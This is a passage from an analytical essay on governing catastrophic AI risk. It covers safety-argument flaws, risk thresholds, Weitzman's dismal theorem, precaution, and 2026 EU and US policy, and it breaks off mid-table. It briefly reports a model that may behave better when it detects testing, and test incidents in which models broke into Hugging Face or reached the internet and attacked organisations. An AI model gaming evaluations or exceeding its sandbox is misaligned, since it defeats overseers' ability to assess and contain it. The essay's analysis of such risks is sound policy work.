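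Correcting the flaw made the risk look smaller, so a flawed safety argument does not necessarily mean that an activity is dangerous. This matters for the hardest number in the formula to estimate, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and his co-authors accepted that nobody knows this number, but argued that the people running the experiment should have to justify a low estimate. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, the chance of destroying the Earth, then home to 6.5 billion people, had to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the chance of a flaw was 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%.

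That seems a reasonable demand for a world-ending risk, but it does not show that the collider was dangerous. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion if the argument is flawed would calculate the second term as one in 10 trillion, and could accept the experiment without worry.

Critics objected that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also applied the formula to their own method. If there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion is correct, the overall probability of disaster is still about one in 10 million.

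They advised having other people repeat the calculations, looking for independent arguments that reach the same conclusion, and assigning one team to attack the case for safety. They praised the three black hole arguments because each still works if the one before it fails.

### When a regulator approves

The formula also applies to a regulator that approves a dangerous activity. Suppose a regulator approves an AI system after concluding that its yearly chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster is one in a million. If 5% of such approvals are mistaken, and a mistakenly approved system has a 1% yearly chance of disaster, the overall chance of disaster is about 1 in 2,000 a year. The expected loss is about $5 billion a year, compared with $10 million using the regulator's estimate.

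Tightening the regulator's target to one in a billion without improving its checks would save about $9.5 million a year, whereas halving its rate of mistaken approvals would save $2.5 billion. To bring the total risk down to one in a million, the regulator would have to make no more than one mistaken approval in 10,000.

The same problem limits aviation's target. If engineers wrongly rated one in 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions as less serious, and each of those failures then happened once in a million hours, the mistakes would add an average of one in a billion per hour to the risk from each condition. That is as much as the target allows. With 100 conditions per aeroplane, nearly 10% of new designs would contain at least one such mistake.

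High stakes therefore call for a tighter target only if the checking is good enough to support it. Beyond that point, the money is better spent on a second, independent check or on limiting the harm from mistakes, for example by deploying a system to a few users first.

### Why AI developers avoid probabilities

In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds beyond which severe risks from their models would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, note that the companies could define these thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use a model. Leading developers have mostly used capabilities. For instance, a developer might promise stronger safeguards for any model that can give a novice serious help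 with making a biological weapon.

Their main reason is that a developer can test what a model can do, but an estimate of the probability of a new kind of catastrophe depends on debatable assumptions. Raman and her co-authors point out that such estimates may give a very broad range instead of a clear cutoff.

But capability is an imperfect proxy for risk. Suppose a model raises an attacker's yearly chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%. If one person tries each year, the model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of an attack, and if ten people try, it adds about 1 percentage point. The capability is the same in both cases, so a developer that sets a single capability threshold is implicitly guessing how many people will try and how well its safeguards will stop them.

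*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough probabilities. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large trials to rely on either. Somebody had to decide, and doing nothing also carried risks. Another advantage of rough numbers is that other people can see and dispute them.

Developers also judge risk relative to a baseline, such as what people can already do with the internet or a competitor's model. This makes some sense, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But the baseline rises with every release. If each new model adds 20% to the risk from those already available, the risk is about six times as high after ten releases, even if everyone considers each 20% increase acceptable. Raman and her co-authors recommend comparisons with an appropriate baseline, but also want safety margins and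 estimates of the likelihood and severity of harm.

Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI developers are setting society's tolerance for risk. In Starr's view, experts in a democracy should measure risks, and the public's representatives should decide which are acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West think AI companies have taken over that decision by appealing to an arms race with China and to speculative existential risks. They are less convincing when they dismiss those risks, since a possible catastrophe is a reason for stricter limits. But a company that profits from a model is badly placed to decide how much risk everyone else should bear, as Boeing was to rate its own software.

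Companies can also weaken the thresholds they set. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a critic's complaint that Anthropic's latest safety policy abandoned the company's commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was under control. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. In established risk management, by contrast, an organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses the risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that frontier AI practices often do not fit these established methods and may undermine them.

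### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states its main claims in words such as "low", "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which cover a wide range of probabilities. Many people would call both a 1% chance and a 1-in-100,000 chance "very unlikely", but the expected loss from a $10 trillion disaster is $100 billion at the first probability and $100 million at the second. One section of the report concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

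METR, an organisation that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities, reviewed that section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, as a best guess, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell, based on examples left out of the public version.

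In terms of the collider formula, METR accepted the conclusion but thought the argument might well be flawed. Safety that depends on limited capabilities is also temporary, because Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable. If the safeguards were reliable too, they could still prevent a catastrophe after the argument from limited capabilities failed. The later black hole arguments were meant to provide the same kind of backup.

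In their review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. The reviewers had more independence than Boeing's delegated employees, but much less than a regulator that could inspect the company and publish its findings.

In March, METR (2026) had judged the risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to be "very low but not negligible". It worried that the model might recognise when it was being tested and behave better than usual. METR was confident partly because people had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is useful evidence against frequent problems but tells us little about rare ones. Ten weeks without a catastrophe only rule out, with 95% confidence, a weekly chance of catastrophe above about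 26%. The absence of smaller incidents is more informative if small failures usually come before large ones.

Two further assessments followed in November, with much greater access to the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger that AI systems will speed up AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A testable threshold should at least let people agree on whether a model has crossed it, and here the developer and an outside reviewer could not be sure whether the models had.

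Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody yet has a settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can check their judgement. Two outsiders found the flaw in the Brookhaven argument because they could read the physicists' reasoning.

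## Climate catastrophe and the argument for precaution

Setting a safety target is hard when nobody knows how bad the worst disaster could be. Economists have debated this problem mainly about climate change, because scientists understand moderate warming fairly well and extreme warming much less. In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that under certain conditions the worst cases outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit calculation, however unlikely they are. Philosophers and lawyers have defended a related idea, the precautionary principle, which holds that the possibility of serious harm can justify action before there is proof that the harm will occur.

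### Averages that never settle

Disasters differ in how quickly larger losses become less likely. For some, the chance of losing more than a given amount halves with every extra $10 billion, an example of what statisticians call a thin tail. Such a disaster has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing more than $100 billion and almost no chance of costing $1 trillion.

With a fat tail, the probability falls slowly as the loss grows, so extreme losses dominate the average. Suppose that a disaster always costs at least $10 billion, and that the chance of a loss above x is $10 billion/x. The chance is then 10% for $100 billion, 1% for $1 trillion and 0.01% for $100 trillion. If an analyst counts every loss above some cap M as if it were exactly M, the average loss is

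$10 billion × (1 + ln(M/$10 billion))

| Cap on losses | Average loss, thin tail | Average loss, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $14.4 billion | $33 billion |
| $1 trillion | $14.4 billion | $56 billion |
| $10 trillion | $14.4 billion | $79 billion |
| $100 trillion | $14.4 billion | $102 billion |

The cap makes no difference with the thin tail, but with the fat tail every tenfold increase in the cap adds another $23 billion to the average, which therefore has no limit.

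A fat tail also makes the judgment-proof problem worse. With losses capped at $100 trillion, disasters would cost $102 billion on average. A developer that could pay up to $500 billion would pay an average of only $49 billion per disaster, even though only one disaster in 50 would cost more than it could pay.

Some fat-tailed distributions have a finite average loss. If the chance of a loss above x falls with the square of x, so that it is 1% for $100 billion and 0.01% for $1 trillion, the average is $20 billion even with no cap on losses. But harm may grow faster than the size of the loss, since losing everything is more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth. If the harm grows with the square of the loss, the average harm is infinite again. Whether the average is finite depends on how fast the harm grows compared with how fast the probability falls.

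### Weitzman's theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, applied this reasoning to the whole world economy. Let C be the world's consumption in about two centuries, as a multiple of today's, after subtracting the damage from climate change. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to poor people than to rich ones, and economists often write its value as

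C^(−α)

where α measures aversion to loss. If α is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much when consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much when consumption has fallen to 1% of today's level.

Weitzman then asked how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. Apart from discounting, the answer is the average of C^(−α) over all possible outcomes. If consumption growth follows a bell curve of known width, this average is finite because the curve has thin tails.

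But nobody knows how wide the curve is. People have to estimate its width from their prior beliefs and a limited number of observations, which Weitzman compares to scientific studies. Allowing for error in that estimate fattens the tails. As collapses become more severe, their probability then falls more slowly than the value of an extra unit rises, so the average value becomes infinite. More studies make the tails thinner, but the average stays infinite after any finite number of them.

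Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. It requires that the possible damage have no known limit, that people remain averse to risk however poor they become, and that their starting beliefs not firmly rule out a very wide probability curve. The theorem is about the value of extra future consumption, not the total harm, though Weitzman thought other measures would behave similarly.

He set a floor under consumption to represent the end of civilisation, rather than conclude that society should pay an infinite amount. The height of the floor depends on λ, the value a society places on its own survival relative to its consumption. Studies of how much people pay to reduce their risk of death suggest that λ is around 100 for an individual. It is presumably much higher for a civilisation, and as λ grows, the theorem's result returns.

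If α is 2, his assumptions imply that the share of consumption worth giving up to avoid a catastrophe with probability p is

pλ/(1 + pλ)

In Weitzman's example, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5% and λ is 1,000, which gives a share of 83%. At the same probability, the share would be 33% if λ were 100 and 98% if λ were 10,000. The share therefore depends almost entirely on λ, which nobody knows how to measure.

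Weitzman averaged the upper ends of 22 studies' estimates of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, and added an allowance for gases that thawing soils would release. He estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these numbers "wildly uncertain" but thought it worse to treat a small, imprecise probability as zero.

Weitzman asked whether such reasoning would "freeze all progress" and said he did not know the full answer. He wanted to judge each danger by how much people know about it. Astronomers know a good deal about asteroids from their orbits and past collisions. He thought genetically modified crops were unlikely to overrun the wild, because countless mutations have already occurred in nature. Climate change worried him more because nothing like it had happened before. He listed "runaway computer systems" among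 perhaps half a dozen other dangers that might be comparable. By his test, advanced AI looks more like climate change than like asteroids, since there is no long record of how such systems behave.

### Nordhaus's reply

The Yale economist William Nordhaus accepted the mathematics but concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions do not hold for a wide range of uncertain situations.

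One of Nordhaus's objections is to treating ruin as infinitely bad. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) imagines that people could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, they should pay even when the chance of a collision is one in 10 to the power of a million, but no society behaves like that. He would treat ruin as extremely bad but not infinitely so. Weitzman's floor has the same effect, and with λ at 1,000 his formula would justify spending next to nothing on that asteroid. The floor only removes the infinity, though, and someone still has to choose λ.

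Nordhaus also doubted that the tail is fat enough. The theorem relies on a statistical model that leaves out some of what scientists know. He estimated from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice that doubling carbon dioxide could not cause more than about 12°C of warming. He also criticised averaging 22 studies, because combining partly independent studies should narrow the range. Weitzman had anticipated the point about an upper limit, arguing that even if physics limits the warming, nobody knows how much damage it would do at that limit.

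To see how fat the tail of economic disasters is, Nordhaus examined output in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of its former level is proportional to

c^t

where a smaller t means a fatter tail. The average value of an extra unit of consumption is finite only if t is greater than α. Nordhaus estimated t at about 4.2 for all declines of more than 15%, but only 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. Taking 3 as a round figure, he concluded that α would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to hold, which is more aversion to risk than economists normally observe.

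His threshold is too high because he estimated t from the chance of falling below a given level but put it into a formula for the probability density, which has an exponent one lower. The correct threshold is 3. Weitzman's α of 2 is still below it, so the conclusion stands, but the margin is small for the most severe declines, where the estimate of 2.4 has a standard error of at least 0.75. A ruined country can also get help from its neighbours, which would be impossible if the whole world collapsed, and historical records only cover disasters that someone survived.

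*Testing the dismal theorem* used three common models of the climate and the economy to look for fat tails in estimates of the damage done by each extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Results from two of the models did not support the theorem. Results from the third did at low discount rates, which give more weight to the distant future. Previously published estimates gave the theorem qualified support.

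Nordhaus's most useful point for choosing institutions is that the theorem does not include policies. A terrible outcome that no policy can prevent should not affect the choice between policies. The choice should depend on how much of the tail each institution would remove. In the fat-tailed example, an agency that prevented every disaster costing less than $1 trillion would stop 99% of disasters but save only $46 billion of the $102 billion average loss. An agency that stopped half of all disasters, whatever their size, would be worth more because it would save $51 billion, even though it would fail 50 times as often.

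### Manson's objection

The precautionary principle has weaker and stronger versions. In the weaker version, a lack of scientific certainty is not a good excuse for doing nothing. Few people object to that, but it does not settle what a government should do. In the stronger version, uncertainty about a serious harm is itself a reason to act.

The philosopher Neil Manson considered an extreme form of the stronger version, in which the mere possibility of catastrophe justifies stopping an activity. He objected that people can connect any action, including the precaution itself, to some imagined catastrophe. A ban on fossil fuels, for instance, might wreck the world economy and lead to a nuclear war. The principle would then forbid both burning fossil fuels and banning them. Sunstein (2003) made the same complaint about ordinary regulation. He argued that the principle, read strictly, "leads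 in no direction at all", because regulating, doing nothing and every step between carry risks.

Defenders of precaution have tried to answer this by limiting which catastrophes count. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, only under certain conditions:

- Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the outcome that maximin guarantees.
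- The other options could lead to outcomes that they could not accept.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic.

The last condition excludes Manson's nuclear war if the story behind it is far-fetched. But somebody has to decide what is realistic, which is hard without a rough idea of probability, and the first condition applies only when that is missing. The second condition is a particular problem for AI, because people who expect AI to cure diseases or end poverty care a great deal about what they would lose by giving it up. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further by denying that any single rule captures people's intuitions about precaution. It suggests a handful of cautious practices, modelled on navigation, that cannot be ranked from weak to strong.

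Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, requires precautions to be proportional, which means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the standard of evidence used to justify it does not also rule it out. If a vague story of catastrophe is enough to justify banning fossil fuels, then a vague story about the ban leading to nuclear war is enough to reject it. A government must therefore demand better evidence, such as a mechanism that scientists have studied. Climate change would meet that standard, and the nuclear war probably would not. Efficiency means choosing the cheaper of two equally good precautions.

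Steel's version gives the clearest answer to Manson, because it does not need exact probabilities and applies the same test to the activity and the ban. When both pass, it yields no recommendation, and the government has to look for a third option, usually a milder one.

### More weight for the worst case

A precautionary approach can also use probabilities while giving extra weight to the worst outcomes. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, supports precautions against worst cases for three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and sometimes nobody can assign probabilities.

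Manson's objection has little force against the first two reasons. Both are reasons to correct a mistake in weighing costs and benefits, and the corrected weighing would still give a far-fetched catastrophe almost no weight. The objection has more force against the third reason, because without probabilities there is no way to tell a likely catastrophe from a far-fetched one.

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) suggests that regulators facing an irreversible harm buy an "option", which means paying now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. One way to do this is to delay the technology that might cause it. Suppose a technology worth $50 billion a year has a 1% chance of causing a permanent net loss of $10 trillion, and a year of research would reveal the danger 80% of the time if it exists. A year's delay costs $50 billion and saves an average of $80 billion. If the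 research would reveal the danger only 40% of the time, the delay saves an average of $40 billion and is not worth it. An imagined catastrophe rarely justifies buying such an option, since research would not reveal much about it.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes between disliking unknown odds and caring more about bad outcomes even when the odds are known. It argues that the second is the better basis for precaution, and that it need not mean considering only the worst case. The extra weight given to the worst case can change which policy is best. In the earlier example comparing liability, prior approval and a ban, the disaster year had a probability of 1%, and liability was best on expected value. Prior approval becomes best if society gives that year a weight of more than about 11%, and the ban becomes best only if the weight exceeds 50%. Maximin,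 which considers only the worst case, gives the disaster year a weight of 100%.

### Surprises that nobody listed

All these rules need a list of possible outcomes, but new technologies often have effects that nobody listed. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin defend precaution on this basis. They argue that people cannot describe a surprise in advance, but know from experience that surprises happen and that many are unpleasant in unfamiliar situations. This gives people a reason to prefer options whose consequences they understand.

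Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, offer a way to quantify such a concern. They add a catch-all, "none of the above", to the list of possibilities. The decision-maker gives each possibility a weight between 0 and 1 for how seriously it should be taken. These weights are not probabilities and need not add up to one. The decision-maker also sets limits on how well or badly things could go in the catch-all case.

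Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to let a company deploy a new AI system. In the listed situations, deploying is never worse than waiting and is better by up to $300 billion. In an unlisted situation, deploying might turn out $5 trillion worse than waiting, or $1 trillion better. If the regulator multiplies each regret by its weight and chooses the option whose largest weighted regret is smaller, waiting is better when the catch-all for unlisted situations has a weight above 6%, and deploying is better when the weight is below that.

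If the $5 trillion and the $1 trillion were swapped, deploying would always be better. The argument from surprise is therefore a good reply to Manson only when there is a reason to expect worse surprises from one option than from the other. There often is such a reason, because waiting usually means carrying on with a familiar way of life. But some precautions, such as a worldwide authority with the power to stop AI development, have never been tried and are just as unfamiliar as the activity they would prevent.

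### Catastrophe on both sides

An authority strong enough to stop dangerous AI everywhere would need to inspect data centres, seize computer chips and punish people who disobey. A government that controlled the authority could use the same powers against its opponents, or keep advanced AI for itself. Governments have often abused emergency powers, so this risk is plausible.

The table below uses assumed figures to compare having no such authority with having a powerful one. AI would bring $10 trillion in benefits without the authority and $6 trillion with it. A dangerous AI system and an abusive authority would each cause a net loss of $1,000 trillion. The chance of a dangerous AI system is 2%, the chance that officials would abuse the power is 0.5%, and the two never occur together.

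| Option (figures in $ trillion) | Neither danger | Dangerous AI | Abusive officials | Worst outcome | Largest regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No authority | 10 | −1,000 | 10 | −1,000 | 1,006 | −10.2 |
| Powerful authority | 6 | 6 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 1.0 |

Maximin gives no guidance because the worst outcomes are equally bad. If tyranny were slightly less bad than an AI catastrophe, maximin would unreasonably select the authority even if officials were almost certain to abuse it.

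Minimax regret favours having no authority, but only by $4 trillion out of about $1,000 trillion. That difference is the benefit the authority would sacrifice. Like maximin, the rule does not depend on how likely either disaster is.

The authority's expected value is about $11 trillion higher than that of having no authority. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would be about $19 trillion lower. The authority is worth having only if the chance of dangerous AI exceeds the chance of abuse by more than about 0.4 percentage points. People who disagree about a world authority for AI may therefore agree about how bad both disasters would be and disagree only about which is more likely.

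Changing the design of the authority may do more good than settling that disagreement. Suppose a weaker agency could inspect and delay AI systems but needed a court's permission to ban one. If it preserved $8 trillion of the benefits, cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 0.4% and had only a 0.05% chance of becoming abusive, its expected value would be about $3.5 trillion, more than either option in the table. Under maximin, this would not count as an improvement, because the worst outcome would still be possible.

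Delaying AI can also allow a disaster that AI would have prevented. If AI would lower the yearly chance of a $10 trillion pandemic from 2% to 1%, each year without it costs $100 billion on average. To justify a one-year delay, the delay would have to reduce the chance of an equally costly AI disaster by more than one percentage point, even before counting AI's other benefits. If the AI disaster would cost $1,000 trillion, that threshold would fall to 0.01 percentage points, so delay is easier to justify when the risk is extinction than when it is a disaster on the scale of a bad pandemic.

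### Does international law require precaution?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They note that scientists disagree about the size of this risk but generally accept that it is not zero. In their view, the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, is a general principle of international law and covers threats to humanity's existence. They argue that this principle, combined with states' duty under human rights law to protect life, requires states to act before the danger is certain.

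Druzin and his co-authors acknowledge that lawyers still debate exactly what the precautionary principle means in law. A government that did not want to regulate AI could deny that it is bound by any version strong enough to require action, and no court could easily force it to comply.

The argument also has to answer Manson's objection. A risk that is "not zero" is too weak a starting point, because the risk of a tyrannical AI authority, which would also threaten people's lives and rights, is not zero either. Druzin and colleagues offer stronger evidence of the danger from AI, citing a 2022 survey in which more than a third of researchers working on language technology thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey does not establish how AI would cause such a catastrophe, but it shows that a substantial share of these researchers take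 the possibility seriously.

Even if the duty exists, it leaves most of the choice between institutions open, since a state might try to meet it with strict liability, a licensing agency or a ban. Steel's requirement of proportionality would help the state choose among these, because the state would have to consider whether a cheaper measure would reduce the danger as much, and whether the chosen measure could itself cause a catastrophe that meets the same standard of evidence.

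### Resilience as an alternative

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to justify policies that limit who may build or use advanced AI. Forecasters can sometimes estimate a probability from similar past events or from a well-tested theory. They have neither for extinction by AI, so their estimates are mostly personal judgements, and experts' judgements differ enormously.

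Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better at withstanding harm and recovering from it. For example, defenders can fix software flaws before attackers exploit them, and companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. These measures also help against human attackers, so they are useful even if the worst fears about AI are wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that restrictions would concentrate AI in a few companies or governments, where one failure could affect everyone.

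Resilience has the advantage of not depending on predictions about which disaster will happen. In the fat-tailed example, a defence that limited every loss to $1 trillion would reduce the average loss from $102 billion to $56 billion without preventing any disasters. But the defence has to work in the largest disasters. One that halved every loss below $1 trillion and did nothing about larger ones would reduce the average only to $79 billion. Nobody can recover from extinction, so resilience reduces that risk only if it stops a smaller disaster from growing into one that causes extinction.

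Those who favour restrictions can reply that governments cannot avoid relying on probabilities. If a rule would cost $10 billion a year and reliably prevent a $10 trillion disaster, a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the yearly chance of the disaster were below 0.1%. That judgement is no more reliable than the estimates Narayanan and Kapoor criticise. Weitzman made much the same argument against climate economists who left extreme warming out of their models because its probability was too uncertain.

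Waiting too long is also a risk. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares AI with a pandemic. Closing borders works best before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it. By the time they know more, it may be too late. If the number of computers affected by an AI failure doubled every week, about 1,000 times as many would be affected after a ten-week wait for better evidence.

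AI capabilities have also surprised experts. Kolt and colleagues cite a set of very hard mathematics problems that the mathematician Terence Tao had expected to be beyond AI for several years. OpenAI's o3 model soon solved more than a quarter of them, compared with 2% for earlier models. Surprises like this make it harder to build defences in time. They also support Narayanan and Kapoor's point that forecasts about AI are unreliable, although this one underestimated AI.

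Kolt and his co-authors want governments to be able to act early and on a large scale, but also to revise their rules as evidence arrives. This would reduce the harm from a false alarm if governments withdraw rules that prove unnecessary. An agency that has grown to enforce a restriction may resist giving it up, and companies that the restriction protects from competitors may resist too. Bills that would require approval before an AI system's release could limit this problem by making the requirement expire unless legislators renew it.

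The case for restricting a system also depends on what it is connected to. Many products now rely on the same few AI models, so a fault in one model can appear in every product that uses it. Resilience suffers if defenders use that model too, because the same fault can make their defenses fail. Kolt and his co-authors think systems with few connections to others probably pose less severe risks. Resilience may be enough for those systems, but regulators have a stronger reason to intervene before anything goes wrong when a model controls power grids or trades in financial markets.

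## The European Union and the United States in 2026

Governments had to deal with AI before economists and philosophers agreed about the worst cases. By December 2026, the European Union (EU) had a regulator with legal power over the most capable models. The US federal government had no equivalent and relied mainly on lawsuits and companies' promises. Three US states had passed their own laws, and members of Congress had proposed a federal regulator.

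### What the EU's regulator can do

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies often build into their products. Since August 2025, developers have had to document these models. Developers of the most powerful ones must also test them, reduce large-scale risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

For the first year, the EU could not enforce these duties. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict sales of a model in the EU or remove the model from the market. The largest fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026).

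The EU AI Act lets developers release a model without the AI Office's permission, whereas the FDA must approve a drug before it is sold. But the office, unlike a court, can act before anyone is injured.

### A 3% fine and a trillion-euro loss

A developer with a turnover of €50 billion would pay at most €1.5 billion. A €1 trillion disaster would cost about 670 times as much, and a €10 trillion disaster about 6,700 times as much.

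The fine may still be large enough, because it punishes carelessness rather than the disaster. Under Glaeser and Shleifer's formula, if the AI Office catches half of all careless developers, a maximum fine of €1.5 billion can enforce precautions that cost up to €750 million a year. If it catches one in ten, the limit is €150 million.

Turnover is a poor measure of danger, though. A company with little revenue can be fined at most €15 million, even if it is training a frontier model. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* mentions that the start-up Safe Superintelligence was valued at $32 billion. The largest fine for a company with that valuation and little revenue would be about 0.05% of the valuation.

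Removing a model from the market is a stronger threat. If the developer with €50 billion in turnover makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, losing them would cost it €10 billion a year. But removal also takes the model away from everyone who uses it safely, so a false alarm would do considerable harm. The developer could also keep running the model outside the EU, and a pandemic or computer worm that began there could still spread to Europe.

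### Does the Act cover testing?

The AI Office's first cases may concern accidents during tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a report that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

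By December 6, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people who said it was preparing to do so that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents. The exemption explicitly mentions testing, which supports their reading. The people Stanciuc cites think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, and another article does require developers of the most powerful models to assess risks that come from a model's development. The exemption also does not cover tests "in real world conditions", although the Act's definition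 of such tests fits a planned trial better than an escape.

If the lawyers are right, the gap matters more as the stakes rise. Suppose a third of the risk of catastrophe comes from unreleased models. Even a perfect regulator of released models would then miss that third, whatever its budget.

### What Europeans can sue for

The Commission had also planned to make lawsuits over AI easier. In 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence. If a victim proved that a company was at fault, courts could also, in some cases, have presumed that the fault caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

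The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers AI by treating software as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Liability is strict, but a victim must still prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. A court can presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose evidence, or if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult. The revised directive also removes countries' option to cap a producer's total liability for identical products at €70 million or more.

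The directive still leaves out many losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. A hacked company or government cannot claim under it, and neither can a person whose only loss is financial. In most cases, a developer can also defend itself by showing that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That defence might succeed most often against claims over AI failures that nobody foresaw.

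Removing the liability cap cannot make a bankrupt company pay, as Fukushima showed. Europe therefore depends mostly on the AI Office for protection against a catastrophe, though it has both regulation and strict liability for ordinary injuries.

### The American preference for existing law

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that legal experts doubt whether existing liability laws are strong enough.

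An AI agent's actions depend on both the developer who trains it and the user who instructs it, and there are few precedents for dividing the blame between them. Courts have also not settled how careful a developer must be. In criminal law, the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. If an agent breaks into a computer while doing a harmless task, prosecutors may find nobody who intended the break-in.

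Some senators seem to share these doubts. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push to hold the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable.

New liability rules could clarify who pays, but they would not solve the judgment-proof problem, in which the liable party doesn't have enough money to cover the damages. Lawsuits are therefore a better remedy for a hacked business than for a disaster that costs $10 trillion.

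### The September accord

In addition to relying on courts, the administration has obtained voluntary commitments from companies. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI.

A White House task force later set deadlines. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors at least a month before the standards are due.

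Earlier, on October 9, after Anthropic revealed a breach, the task force had warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and threatened unspecified consequences for delay. Companies may well comply, since they have reasons to stay on good terms with the government. But breaking a voluntary promise is not necessarily illegal, and a future president could lose interest in the accord.

### Three bills in Congress

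*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
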